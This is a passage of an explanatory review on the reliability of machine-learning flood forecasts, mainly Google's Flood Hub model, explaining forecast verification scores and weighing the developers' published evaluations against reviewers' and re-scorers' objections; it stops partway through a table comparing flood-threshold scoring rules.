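# Reliability of AI-based flood early-warning systems in water management and disaster preparedness

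## How a flood warning is made and how its errors are counted

A flood early-warning system forecasts high water on a river and warns people while they still have time to act. Floods are the most frequent natural disaster. About 1.8 billion people, nearly a quarter of the world's population, live where a very large flood would leave more than 15 centimetres of water. *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* (Tran, Huan and colleagues) cites older estimates that warnings cut flood deaths by up to 43% and economic losses by 35 to 50%.

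Machine learning now does part of the forecasting. Hydrologists first tried neural networks on river flow in the early 1990s, but the method became a serious rival to conventional models only after 2018, when researchers began training one network on the records of hundreds or thousands of rivers at once. Slater, Blougouras and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology* and concluded that such networks typically outperform conventional river models. Google uses such a network to publish forecasts up to seven days ahead for more than 80 countries.

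Specialists disagree about whether anyone should act on these forecasts yet. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, who developed Google's system, consider its forecasts reliable enough to issue now, including on rivers without gauges (*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, 2024). Li, Razavi and colleagues counted the same system's errors under stricter rules and want better evidence before anyone relies on it (*When are AI models ready for deployment?*, 2026). A third position, based on a comparison with professional forecasters in California and Nevada, is that human forecasters should stay in charge (*The value of forecasters in the loop in real time flood forecasting*, 2026).

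### From rainfall to action

Suppose a river will flood on a Friday. On the Monday before, a weather centre forecasts rain, temperature and sunshine over the river's basin, the land that drains to one outlet. A river model uses this forecast and the weather of the past months to predict the flow at the outlet for each day ahead. For Friday, it predicts 900 cubic metres per second. The flood threshold, the flow that counts as a flood there, was set beforehand at 800, so the forecast exceeds it. A hydrological service then decides whether to warn, and mayors, dam operators, aid agencies and households decide how to respond.

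Learned models can be used at two points in this chain, the weather forecast and the river model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a neural-network weather model operationally, and *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as competitive with physics-based models. Most of the dispute is about the river model.

Flood warnings usually depend on human forecasters as well as a river model. *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*, published in Eos, describes two arrangements. Most real-time systems require a forecaster in the loop, an expert on the local river who interprets and adjusts the computed forecast before it goes out. With a forecaster over the loop, the forecasts run automatically and the expert supervises, stepping in only when something looks wrong.

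An accurate forecast can still fail to protect people if they do not receive or understand the warning. Before Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, forecasters predicted the landfall accurately two days ahead, but many residents did not understand the term "storm surge", and more than 7,000 people died. In the floods of July 2021 in Germany and Belgium, the authorities issued warnings, but many residents did not receive them in time through official channels. Tran and colleagues, who collect these cases, argue that the largest gaps are now in spreading warnings and responding to them, more than in prediction. Their evidence comes largely from very deadly and costly disasters, for which agencies had a usable forecast, so it applies less well to rivers that have never had one.

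### What the river model does

A river does not respond to today's rain alone. Fifty millimetres on dry soil may barely raise it, while the same rain on soaked ground or melting snow can send it over its banks. Any river model therefore has to carry forward an account of the water already in the basin. Hydrologists write this as

$$S_t = f(I_t, S_{t-1}), \qquad O_t = g(I_t, S_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the weather on day $t$, $S_t$ is the water in store (snow, soil moisture, groundwater) and $O_t$ is the flow. In a conventional model, hydrologists specify the stores and the equations that link them, then tune the parameters until the output matches measured flow. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which ECMWF runs for the European Union's Copernicus emergency service, works this way.

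The usual learned river model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It has the same form, except that nobody specifies the stores. The network has a set of memory cells, which are simply numbers. They start at zero, and the network updates them once for every day of weather. In the notation of *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019), the update is

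$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $\odot$ means that corresponding entries multiply. The forget gate $f_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each cell survives from the day before. The cell update $g_t$ is new information from the day's weather, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters each cell. An output gate then controls how much of the memory feeds into that day's flow. A cell that tracks snow, for example, would have a forget gate near 1 all winter while each snowfall adds to it, and the gate would drop in the spring thaw as the cell empties. Training consists of adjusting the weights behind these gates until the predicted flows come close to the measured ones.

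*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, describes the second version of Google's flood model. The model uses daily rain, temperature, radiation, air pressure and snow from weather forecasts, plus satellite and rain-gauge estimates for past days. It also uses 92 fixed features of each basin, such as elevation, soil texture, forest cover and reservoir volume, which allow one set of weights to serve both a steep alpine basin and a flat tropical one. The model processes 365 days of weather and predicts the average flow for each of the next seven days. Because it works in daily averages, it understates the size of floods that rise and fall within a few hours.

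The first version of the model did not use measured river flow as an input, because Nearing and colleagues could not count on live measurements everywhere. As a result, nothing corrects the model's memory when it no longer matches the real river. Both versions produce a probability distribution for each day's flow, but the developers took one central value from it for testing (the median in the first version, the mean in the second), and the published scores apply only to that value.

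To test whether the memory holds anything like soil water and snow, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a small LSTM with ten units on each of two American basins, one of them snowy, and traced how many days of past weather affected each day's prediction. In the snowy basin, fewer than 10 to 20 days affected the prediction in late summer. The number rose through the winter to 140 or 150 days at the thaw, about as long as the snow had been piling up.

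In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to predict flow in 669 basins in Great Britain, without giving it data on soil moisture or snow depth. A simple linear regression from the network's memory cells matched both quantities well, with $R^2$ above 0.8. They confirmed that the match was specific to each basin and date by shuffling the data between places or shifting them in time. However, the soil moisture in the main test came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, so the regression compared the network with another model. The results are decent evidence that the network stores the right kind of information, but they don't show whether it uses that information properly in a flood bigger than any in its training record.

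Developers can train a network only on rivers with flow measurements, but only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries have the fewest public records. In this field, a basin counts as gauged if its flow measurements were used in training, and ungauged otherwise. To test performance on ungauged basins, developers leave some rivers that have gauges out of the training, then compare the network's predictions for those rivers with their flow records.

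### Lead time and return period

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast issued on Monday for a flood on Friday has a lead time of four days. A nowcast has zero lead time and estimates a river's current flow. Nowcasts are useful because nobody measures the flow of most rivers. To test longer lead times, researchers need reforecasts, which they compute for past dates using only the information available then.

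Li and colleagues warn against confusing lead time with timing error. A lead time of four days is an advantage. But if a forecast puts the peak on Friday and it comes on Wednesday, the timing error is two days, whatever the lead time. Anyone who planned to leave on Thursday will still be there when the flood peaks.

Forecasters grade floods by return period, the average interval between floods of at least a given size. A 10-year flood has a 10% chance of being reached in any year, but such floods don't come at regular intervals. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a given decade is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The flood threshold for a return period is the flow that marks a flood of that size on a particular river. Hydrologists estimate it by fitting a statistical curve to the river's record, a method that is less reliable for long return periods. The dataset of Nearing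 and colleagues contains 152,259 years of records from 5,680 gauges, an average of about 27 years each, so estimating the threshold for a 100-year flood at most gauges means extrapolating well beyond the record.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once there is a threshold, each forecast is either a warning or not, and each outcome is either a flood or not. That gives four possibilities, which NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, lays out as a two-by-two table of hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. With $H$ hits, $F$ false alarms and $M$ misses,

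$$\text{precision} = \frac{H}{H+F}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{H}{H+M}$$

Precision is the share of warnings that a flood followed. Recall is the share of floods that had a warning; meteorologists call it the probability of detection. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2H}{2H+F+M}$$

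It runs from 0 to 1 and falls towards 0 if either part does.

In any one year, a gauge has a 20% chance of reaching its five-year flood threshold, so 1,000 gauges would have about 200 such floods, though the number would vary widely from year to year because neighbouring rivers flood together. If recall is 50%, 100 of the 200 floods had a warning (hits) and 100 did not (misses). If precision is 40%, the 100 hits are 40% of all warnings, so there were 250 warnings, of which 150 were false alarms. The table below shows these results, treating each gauge as one yes-or-no case for the year.

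| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 hits | 150 false alarms | 250 |
| No warning | 100 misses | 650 correct rejections | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The F1 score is 200/450, or 0.44, which is a realistic figure. For five-year floods, Nearing and colleagues found mean F1 scores between 0.21 in South America and 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific for their model, and between 0.15 and 0.32 for GloFAS. They scored each gauge separately and then averaged the results. The individual scores are noisy because a gauge with 30 years of data will have recorded only about six five-year floods, so one extra hit raises its recall by 17 percentage points.

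F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Swapping the two percentages in the example, to 40% recall and 50% precision, gives 80 hits, 80 false alarms and 120 misses. F1 is still 0.44, though there are 20 more misses and 70 fewer false alarms. Which version is better depends on the cost-loss ratio, the cost of acting on a warning divided by the loss that acting prevents.

The count also depends on what the evaluator accepts as a hit. Nearing and colleagues accepted a warning if the predicted and measured flows crossed their thresholds within two days of each other, while Li and colleagues required both crossings on the same day. That change alone lowered the median F1 score of Google's model for five-year floods at zero lead time from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

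### Two false-alarm figures with nearly the same name

The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were wrong, which equals one minus precision. In the example it is 150/250, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of flood-free occasions on which a warning went out, here 150/800, or 19%. Meteorologists also call this rate the probability of false detection, a clumsier name but much harder to misread.

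The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an occasion. If we count days instead of years, and each flood and each warning lasts one day, the 1,000 gauges have 364,800 flood-free days. The same 150 false alarms then give a rate of 0.04%, although the forecasts haven't changed and the ratio is still 60%. For rare events, almost any system can have a tiny false-alarm rate.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, misleads for the same reason. The example system is right on 99.93% of days, but a system that never issued a warning would be right on 99.95%. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* gives the classic example. In 1884 the forecaster Finley reported 96.6% accuracy in predicting tornadoes, and his peers pointed out that he would have reached 98.2% by always forecasting no tornado.

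Researchers often confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-alarm rate. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, a 2009 notice correcting its writers' own misuse of the terms, surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Li and colleagues later made the same mistake. They report "false positive rates" of 93%, 98% and 99% for Google's model on 10-, 50- and 100-year floods, but these figures are one minus the precision they found (7%, 2% and 1%), which makes them false-alarm ratios.

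At a precision of 1% and a recall of about 6%, the model issues roughly six false warnings for every real 100-year flood. Such a flood comes on average once in about 36,500 days, so the daily false-alarm rate is near 0.02%. A reader who mistook the 99% false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false, for this rate would imagine a system that sounds the alarm nearly every day. The forecasts are still unreliable for people who receive a warning, since only 1% of warnings are correct.

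### Scores for the whole record

Hydrologists have older measures that do not involve floods as such. These compare the whole predicted flow record, day by day, with the measured one. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_{\text{sim}}(t) - Q_{\text{obs}}(t))^2}{\sum_t (Q_{\text{obs}}(t) - \bar{Q}_{\text{obs}})^2}$$

where $Q_{\text{sim}}$ is the predicted flow, $Q_{\text{obs}}$ the measured flow and $\bar{Q}_{\text{obs}}$ its average. A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the average flow every day scores 0, and anything below 0 is worse than that. The Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) splits the error into three parts:

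$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations and $\beta$ is the ratio of their means. A perfect prediction again scores 1, but Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, showed that the average flow scores $1 - \sqrt{2}$, about −0.41, rather than 0, because it has the right mean but no variation or correlation. Cohen and colleagues make the common mistake of giving this score as 0, but this does not affect their results because they report the three parts separately.

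A model can have excellent NSE and KGE scores and still miss every flood. For example, a river might run at 100 cubic metres per second for 180 days of the year, at 300 for another 180, and at 600 during a five-day flood, with the flood threshold at 500. A model that predicts every ordinary day exactly but puts the flood at 450 has an NSE of 0.97 and a KGE of 0.94. Yet its predictions never reach the threshold, so it issues no warning and its recall is zero. Its scores are high mostly because it predicts the seasons correctly, and the difference between the dry and wet seasons makes up about four-fifths of the variation in this record.

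A forecast can also score poorly and still be useful for flood warning. Knoben and colleagues took a measured record from a river with very peaky flow and added 0.7 millimetres a day to it, which nearly doubled the total volume of water. The NSE stayed at 0.96 but the KGE fell to 0.03, even though the peaks barely changed and a flood forecaster might have been satisfied with the result. The researchers recommend choosing the measure to fit the purpose and comparing the score with an explicit benchmark.

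This problem also occurs on real rivers. AIFL, the learned river model that Taccari and colleagues built at ECMWF, reached a median NSE of 0.53 and a median modified KGE of 0.66 across 2,003 basins in 2021 to 2024, but it tends to underestimate flood peaks. Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem when they added rain and temperature forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, to Google's system. The predictions followed the rise and fall of the rivers more closely and the NSE went up, but the predicted flows varied less than before. They attribute this to training AI weather models to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts that understate extremes at longer lead times. Brunner, Melsen and colleagues (2020), in *Flood hazard and change impact assessments may profit from rethinking model calibration*, found that conventional river models tuned on KGE alone also have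 limited reliability for judging flood hazard.

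## The case for issuing learned forecasts now

Advocates of issuing learned forecasts now point first to ungauged rivers. Hydrologists tune a conventional model to each river separately, using a long flow record that most rivers lack. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made prediction in ungauged basins its theme for 2003 to 2012, and at the end of the decade it reported that much of the success had still come in gauged basins. Low- and middle-income countries, where gauges are scarcest, have almost 90% of the people exposed to floods. A town on an ungauged river in one of these countries cannot get a well-tuned local forecast, so its only alternatives to a learned forecast are a weaker global one or none at all.

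Google staff have made the case most openly. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, describe the aim as a world where "no one should be surprised by a natural disaster". Cohen (2024), in *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, argues that even forecasts nobody has been able to check can help governments and aid organisations that have no other data. Nearing and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that bringing warning systems in developing countries up to rich-country standards would save 23,000 lives a year. That estimate covers weather services and evacuation as well as river forecasts, so a better river model would provide only part of the benefit.

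The case for issuing learned forecasts now rests on two claims. The first, which Google's researchers have tested twice, is that these forecasts beat the available alternative on unmeasured rivers. The second is that a forecast that beats the alternative is worth publishing, which doesn't follow automatically. Where the alternative is no forecast at all, a poor one can do harm. If a mayor evacuates a town for a flood that never comes, money has been spent and people may ignore the next warning. The developers address this risk mainly by limiting what the general public sees on Flood Hub, Google's public forecast site, to locations where the model has passed a check.

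### The first version and its five-day claim

Nearing and colleagues tested the first version of Google's model on 5,680 gauges from the Global Runoff Data Center, an international archive of river records. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and predicted the flow for each group with a model trained on the other nine. They also excluded from training the years being predicted and a year on either side, because the model uses 365 days of past weather. Their headline results come from this random split. Because it can place a training gauge a few kilometres upstream of a test gauge, they repeated the test with whole continents, climate zones and river systems left out.

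The comparison between the model and GloFAS gave GloFAS one advantage. Its operators had tuned it on 1,144 gauges, and its scores include some of those gauges and some of the tuning years.

The researchers calculated flood thresholds separately for the measured flow and for each model's simulated flow. A model that always puts the flow a third too low can still score perfectly, because its threshold is also a third too low. This suits warning services on unmeasured rivers, where forecasters can run the model on past weather to calculate its flood threshold. However, a good score does not show that the model predicts the amount of water correctly.

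The table shows how often each system had the higher F1 score at zero lead time.

| Return period | Learned model better | Equivalent | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% of gauges | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 years | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Ties become common for the 10-year flood, probably because a typical gauge has recorded only two or three of them and both systems often catch the same ones or none. GloFAS still did better at about a quarter or more of the gauges in every row. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems for one-year floods in Africa or for five- and ten-year floods in Asia.

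The study became known for its claim about lead time. It compared learned forecasts for each day ahead with GloFAS nowcasts, because the current version of GloFAS had no full-year archive of reforecasts. At five days ahead, the learned forecasts were slightly better than the nowcasts for one-year floods and not significantly different for two-year and five-year floods.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also reported the size of the differences, which were 0.0002 standard deviations for two-year floods (2,162 gauges) and 0.025 for five-year floods (1,298 gauges). If the gauges are roughly independent, a true gap much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely with samples this large. The claim that the five-day forecasts match GloFAS therefore holds under the study's own method of counting hits, which Li and colleagues dispute. However,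 GloFAS has low F1 scores for five-year floods, so matching it is a modest standard.

A less well-known result supports the first step of the argument more directly. GloFAS's operators tune it to a score called KGE. On that score, the learned model did about as well on rivers absent from its training as GloFAS did on rivers where it had been tuned, though GloFAS reproduced the variability of flow better on those rivers.

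Nearing and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from mapped features such as basin area and evaporation, whether the forecasts' F1 score at a gauge would be above or below average. It was right about 73% of the time, which makes it useful to a service deciding which rivers to leave out. A second classifier, meant to pick the better of the two systems for each river, mostly failed. It chose the learned model in 70% of the cases where GloFAS was better.

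### How the second version works

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published a preprint on version 2 of the model, which now runs Flood Hub, with changes to the training data, neural network and weather inputs. The number of training gauges rose from 5,680 to nearly 16,000, mostly through Caravan, an open dataset that hydrologists assemble from national collections. According to Cohen, the added gauges are in Europe, North America and South America, so none are in Africa or Asia, where the case for global forecasts rests largely on the lack of gauges.

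The first version used two LSTMs in sequence. One processed the past year's weather and the other processed the seven forecast days. A small network converted the first LSTM's memory into a starting memory for the second. Sometimes that starting memory fell outside the second LSTM's normal range. The first few days of the forecast then partly reflected the second LSTM's adjustment to its starting memory instead of the rain, and the predicted flow could jump when the forecast began.

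In version 2, the developers stacked the two LSTMs, each with 512 memory cells, and ran both over the whole period, past and future. The first takes in the weather of the past year. The second takes in the weather forecasts and the first LSTM's output for each day, and predicts the flow. Because there is no handover at the start of the forecast, the jump disappears.

The weather comes from four providers: ECMWF's forecast, GraphCast, NASA's satellite rainfall estimates and a rainfall product that NOAA bases on rain gauges. A network that joins all of these into one long list of numbers cannot run if one of them is missing, unless someone fills the gap with a substitute. Version 2 instead passes each product, together with the basin's fixed features, through its own small network, called an embedding network, which turns it into 20 numbers. It then averages whichever sets have arrived:

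$$\bar{e}_t = \frac{\sum_p m_{p,t}\, e_{p,t}}{\sum_p m_{p,t}}$$

Here $e_{p,t}$ is the set of numbers for product $p$ on day $t$, and $m_{p,t}$ is 1 if the product is available and 0 otherwise. If NASA's estimate is late, the average covers the other three. During training the developers randomly dropped inputs with a probability of 0.1 so that the network would learn to handle gaps. Loike, Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources*, say the design keeps the model running during weather data outages. However, Cohen and colleagues did not score the model with inputs missing, so their results don't show how accurate it is during an outage. For the days ahead, only ECMWF's forecast and GraphCast are available, so losing one leaves the flood forecast dependent on the other.

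Version 2 builds the probability distribution for each day's flow by adding up several asymmetric Laplace curves. Each curve is a sharp peak with a different slope on either side:

$$p(q) = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{\tau_k(1-\tau_k)}{b_k}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(q-\mu_k)\,(\tau_k - \mathbb{1}[q<\mu_k])}{b_k}\right)$$

For curve $k$, $\mu_k$ is the position of the peak, $b_k$ its width, $\tau_k$ its lopsidedness and $w_k$ its share of the total. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[q<\mu_k]$ is 1 when the flow $q$ is below the peak and 0 otherwise. Lopsided curves suit rivers, which can rise far above their usual flow but cannot fall far below it. In principle a water manager could read off the chance that Friday's flow will pass the flood threshold, which is more useful than a single predicted flow. Cohen and colleagues scored only the mean of the distribution, so their paper does not show whether those chances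 are right.

### What the second test found

Cohen and colleagues tested version 2 on 1,222 basins over the years 2016 to 2023. For the gauged test, they trained the model on each basin's flow in other years only. They also trained a copy without GraphCast, to separate the effect of the new weather input from the rest of the upgrade. These are the median NSE scores:

| Version 2 | Gauged, day 0 | Gauged, day 7 | Ungauged, day 7 |
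|---|---|---|---|
| Without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| With GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The square root of one minus the NSE gives the typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the river's flow. A score of 0.83 means a typical error of about 41% of the standard deviation, 0.64 means 60%, and 0.48 means 72%. Both versions of Google's model scored well above GloFAS, which the researchers could compare on 931 of the basins, and above GEOGLOWS, which routes ECMWF's runoff predictions through a detailed map of the world's rivers.

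On ungauged rivers, the new network and the extra gauges together brought no improvement. Version 2 without GraphCast had a median of 0.37 at day 7, the same as version 1, so the whole gain came from better weather forecasts. This is a problem for the argument because its case is strongest on ungauged rivers, and the developers had nearly tripled the number of training gauges. The location of the new gauges may explain some of the result. The two versions were also tested differently, version 1 on ten rotating groups and version 2 on a single set of held-out basins, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

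Being left out of training lowered the typical basin's NSE by 0.12 at day 0 and 0.10 at day 7. (The medians in the table differ by 0.16 at day 7 because the two lists have different middle basins.) Without local data, version 2 with GraphCast lost a larger share of its score than version 2 without GraphCast. Forecasts were most accurate in wet and snowy basins and least accurate in dry ones, where rivers rise quickly and the result depends on getting the rain right. Among ungauged basins, forecasts improved least in those with large lakes and reservoirs.

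### Six days, two days or one

The preprint's main finding is that version 2 "extends the reliable predictive horizon by 6 days in gauged basins", and by one day in ungauged basins, relative to the version 1 nowcast. Cohen and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare version 2's NSE in each basin at a given lead time with version 1's NSE at day 0. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the ranks of the basins where version 2 did worse add up to more than chance would explain. Cohen and colleagues treated a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that version 2 was worse, and anything above 0.05 as showing that it was equivalent or better. The reported gains of six days and one day are the last lead times that passed this test.

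Taking the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equivalence reverses the logic of the test. Suppose a new forecast does worse than the old nowcast in 7 basins out of 10. A sign test, a simpler relative of the Wilcoxon test that counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.17, so the two count as equivalent under this rule. If the new forecast does worse in 70 basins out of 100, the p-value is below 0.0001 and they no longer count as equivalent, even though the new forecast does worse in the same share of basins. Testing a model on fewer basins can therefore give it a longer extension. Cohen and colleagues also wrongly call the extension "statistically significant" in their conclusions, when it consists of the lead times at which the test found no significant difference.

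The six-day figure may still be roughly right. With 1,222 basins, the test would very probably have detected it if version 2 at day 6 had been much worse than the old nowcast across most basins. But the paper does not give the size of the difference or a margin of error. The usual remedy is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 0.02 in NSE, and then test whether the data rule out a loss that large. Outsiders could do this because Google has published the model outputs.

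Google had earlier reported a smaller gain from the same upgrade. In November 2024, Cohen reported that the new model's seven-day forecasts matched the old model's five-day forecasts on 3,079 basins, a gain of two days. Loike and colleagues repeated that figure in 2026. The discrepancy is partly due to measuring the gain from different starting points. The model forecasts only seven days ahead, so a gain measured from the old five-day forecast cannot exceed two days, while one measured from the old nowcast can reach seven.

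Even so, the two results are difficult to reconcile. If version 2 at day 6 is as good as version 1 at day 0, and version 2 at day 7 is only as good as version 1 at day 5, then version 1 lost no more skill in five days than version 2 loses in one. That is hard to believe, because version 2's median skill in gauged basins falls by less than 0.03 a day on average. The results more likely come from different mixes of basins, as the 2024 announcement does not separate gauged from ungauged rivers.

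The gain over version 1's nowcast is six days in basins with flow records, where a national service could tune its own model, but one day in basins where the alternative is a weak forecast or none. For people deciding whether to use the forecasts, this difference matters more than the statistics.

### What the reviewers asked

The preprint by Cohen and colleagues is under open review at *Geoscientific Model Development*. In the public discussion, Dai Yamazaki called the topic important and suitable for publication after revision. His main concern was that some test basins may have been ungauged for version 1 but gauged for version 2, which had far more training data. In those basins, part of the improvement would come from the local record rather than a better model. He asked for separate results for basins that changed status and basins that did not.

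The preprint's test basins all come from the locations in version 1's published runs, which suggests that the developers could have trained version 1 on them. But the preprint does not identify which basins they used for training, so this remains unconfirmed.

All the scientific reviewers objected that a paper on flood forecasting had no flood scores. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, contrasted this with the 2024 study, which had scored floods of four return periods. They asked for errors in the height and timing of peaks, and for hits and false alarms at flood thresholds. The gap is serious because adding GraphCast raised the NSE but smoothed the predicted flows. Cohen and colleagues have shown that version 2 follows rivers better over the whole year, but not that it warns of floods better than version 1 did.

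Konold and Schulz also questioned the training data. ECMWF's archived forecasts begin around 2012 and GraphCast's around 2016, while the flow records go back to 1980. The developers filled the earlier years with a reanalysis, assuming it resembles the forecasts closely enough. In their own study of 451 basins, Konold and Schulz had found systematic differences between the same reanalysis and ECMWF's forecasts, large enough to substantially degrade a model's skill. They suggested comparing the products over the years when all of them exist, which would need no new data.

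They also questioned how much the six-day figure shows. Many gauged rivers report their flow in near real time, and earlier research found that feeding such measurements into a learned model improves its forecasts substantially. Version 2 does not use them. A better learned forecast may therefore already be possible on those rivers, so beating version 1's nowcast is little evidence that version 2 is the one to issue.

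Wenzhong Li, the other reviewer (not the Li who led the re-scoring of version 1), argued that the paper had tested only part of a flood forecasting system. He pointed to an earlier description of Google's system, *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Metzger, Barshai and colleagues, 2022), which divides the system into data validation, forecasts of river level, maps of the land that will flood, and distribution of alerts. The system began operating in 2018 for large rivers with gauges. Errors in the parts other than forecasting also reach the public, and an NSE score for daily flow does not measure them.

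By 3 November 2026, Cohen and colleagues had posted neither a reply in the discussion nor a revised paper. None of these objections shows that version 2 is worse than its developers believe, and several would take little work to settle.

### Flood Hub and the open-source release

Flood Hub's coverage has grown much faster than the evidence behind it. It covered 80 countries and 460 million people before the upgrade, and 100 countries and 700 million people in November 2024. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* now puts coverage at 2 billion people in more than 150 countries. These figures count people who live in areas with a forecast, and far fewer will receive or notice a warning. *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the site has also carried flash-flood forecasts since March 2026. A separate model estimates the chance of a flash flood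 in the next 24 hours for urban squares 20 kilometres across. No archive of past flash floods existed, so Google's researchers used the language model Gemini to extract 2.6 million records from news reports and trained the forecasting model on those.

On rivers without gauges, the developers check the forecasts against satellite radar images. They find dates when the modeled flow exceeded its 10-year threshold and see whether an image from the same time shows flooded land. The satellite passes over only once every 12 days, so it misses many floods. To fill the gaps, the developers also accept a location if a nearby river with similar hydrology has passed the check, which adds 30% more locations. The satellite images can confirm that the model detected some large floods, but they are much less suited to counting false alarms, because a flood missing from the images may have happened when the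 satellite was elsewhere.

A separate layer for experts shows close to 250,000 forecast points, including some that the developers could not check and some whose checks "did not produce sufficiently high quality". Cohen presents this layer as a resource for researchers and for places with no other data. The argument for issuing forecasts now is clearest in those places, but so is the risk, because an official with no other forecast may have little basis for judging which points to trust.

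In June 2026 Google released the code for both versions of the model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. In *The next chapter in flood resilience*, Nearing and Cohen (2026) want national weather and water services to train the model on their own records while keeping control of their data. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tried this first. It found the forecasts comparable to those of conventional models tuned to local rivers, though the announcement gives no scores. The institute also wrote an adapter for Delft-FEWS, software that many flood agencies use to run their models. The trial extends the case for learned forecasts to countries with gauges and conventional models, but it offers little guidance on rivers without records.

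The announcement also repeats the gains of six days and one day "relative to the previous version" without mentioning that the comparison is with the old nowcast. A forecaster could easily take this to mean that every forecast is now good for six more days.

A service that wants to use the code has to train its own copy. OpenHydroNet's *Quick Start* manual has users download Caravan's flow records, while the weather data comes directly from Google's cloud storage. Its worked example trains on five basins and tests on eight, three of them new to the model. The manual warns that the example uses the same years for tuning and final testing, which a real evaluation should not do. For agencies that would rather use Google's forecasts than build their own, Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources* lists a data feed, limited mainly to non-commercial use, and simulated flows for 1980 to 2023.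 An agency with even a short flow record can compare those simulations with its own measurements before relying on the forecasts.

According to Loike and colleagues, the released code closely approximates the system behind Flood Hub but is not identical to it. Juan Antonio Añel, an executive editor of the journal reviewing version 2, told the Google developers that GitHub, the code-sharing site they had used, is not a permanent archive, and that the journal could not accept the paper until they deposited the code and data in one.

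## The case that the evidence does not yet support deployment

The reviewers of version 2 asked Google for counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Those counts exist for version 1, and Li and seven colleagues think lenient scoring rules made the results look far better than they are. Most of the group are academics, but two work for the flood forecasting services of Alberta and Manitoba. The group took the predictions and scoring code that Google had released, changed the rules for counting a flood, and reran the code on 5,065 river basins with flow records.

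Razavi, Li and colleagues do not object to the network itself, and they accept that learned models have beaten conventional ones in many studies of nowcasts and short lead times. They object to four of the choices made in evaluating it: the flood thresholds came partly from the model's own flows, a warning could be off by two days and still count, "extreme" meant a ten-year flood or smaller, and the model was compared only with GloFAS. Their journal paper mostly refers to "subjective choices", while their conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (2025), describes "multiple critical flaws" that inflate the model's skill.

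Li and colleagues call the 5,065 basins gauged, meaning only that someone measured the flow there. Google's headline scores came from models that had not trained on the river being scored. The re-scoring starts from those published scores, so it almost certainly also covers rivers the model had not trained on. That is a harder test than a national service would face on its own rivers, but it is the right one for the argument about ungauged basins.

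### Whose flood threshold?

A model might underestimate the flow of a river whose ten-year flood, based on gauge records, is 1,000 cubic metres per second. Running the model on decades of past weather and fitting the usual statistical curve to its flows might then give a ten-year flood of 700. One day the model predicts 750 and the river reaches 1,050.

Google's researchers compared each flow with its own threshold, 700 for the prediction and 1,000 for the river. Li and colleagues compared both flows with the measured threshold of 1,000. When the river is above 1,000, a prediction between 700 and 1,000 is therefore a hit under the first method and a miss under the second.

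They also describe two situations in which the model gets the flow almost exactly right but still counts as wrong under Google's rule. The table gives numbers for all three cases, each with a measured threshold of 1,000.

| River reaches | Model predicts | Model's own threshold | Scored with own thresholds | Scored with measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 750 | 700 | Hit | Miss |
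| 800 | 790 | 700 | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| 1,050 | 1,040 | 1,200 | Miss | Hit |

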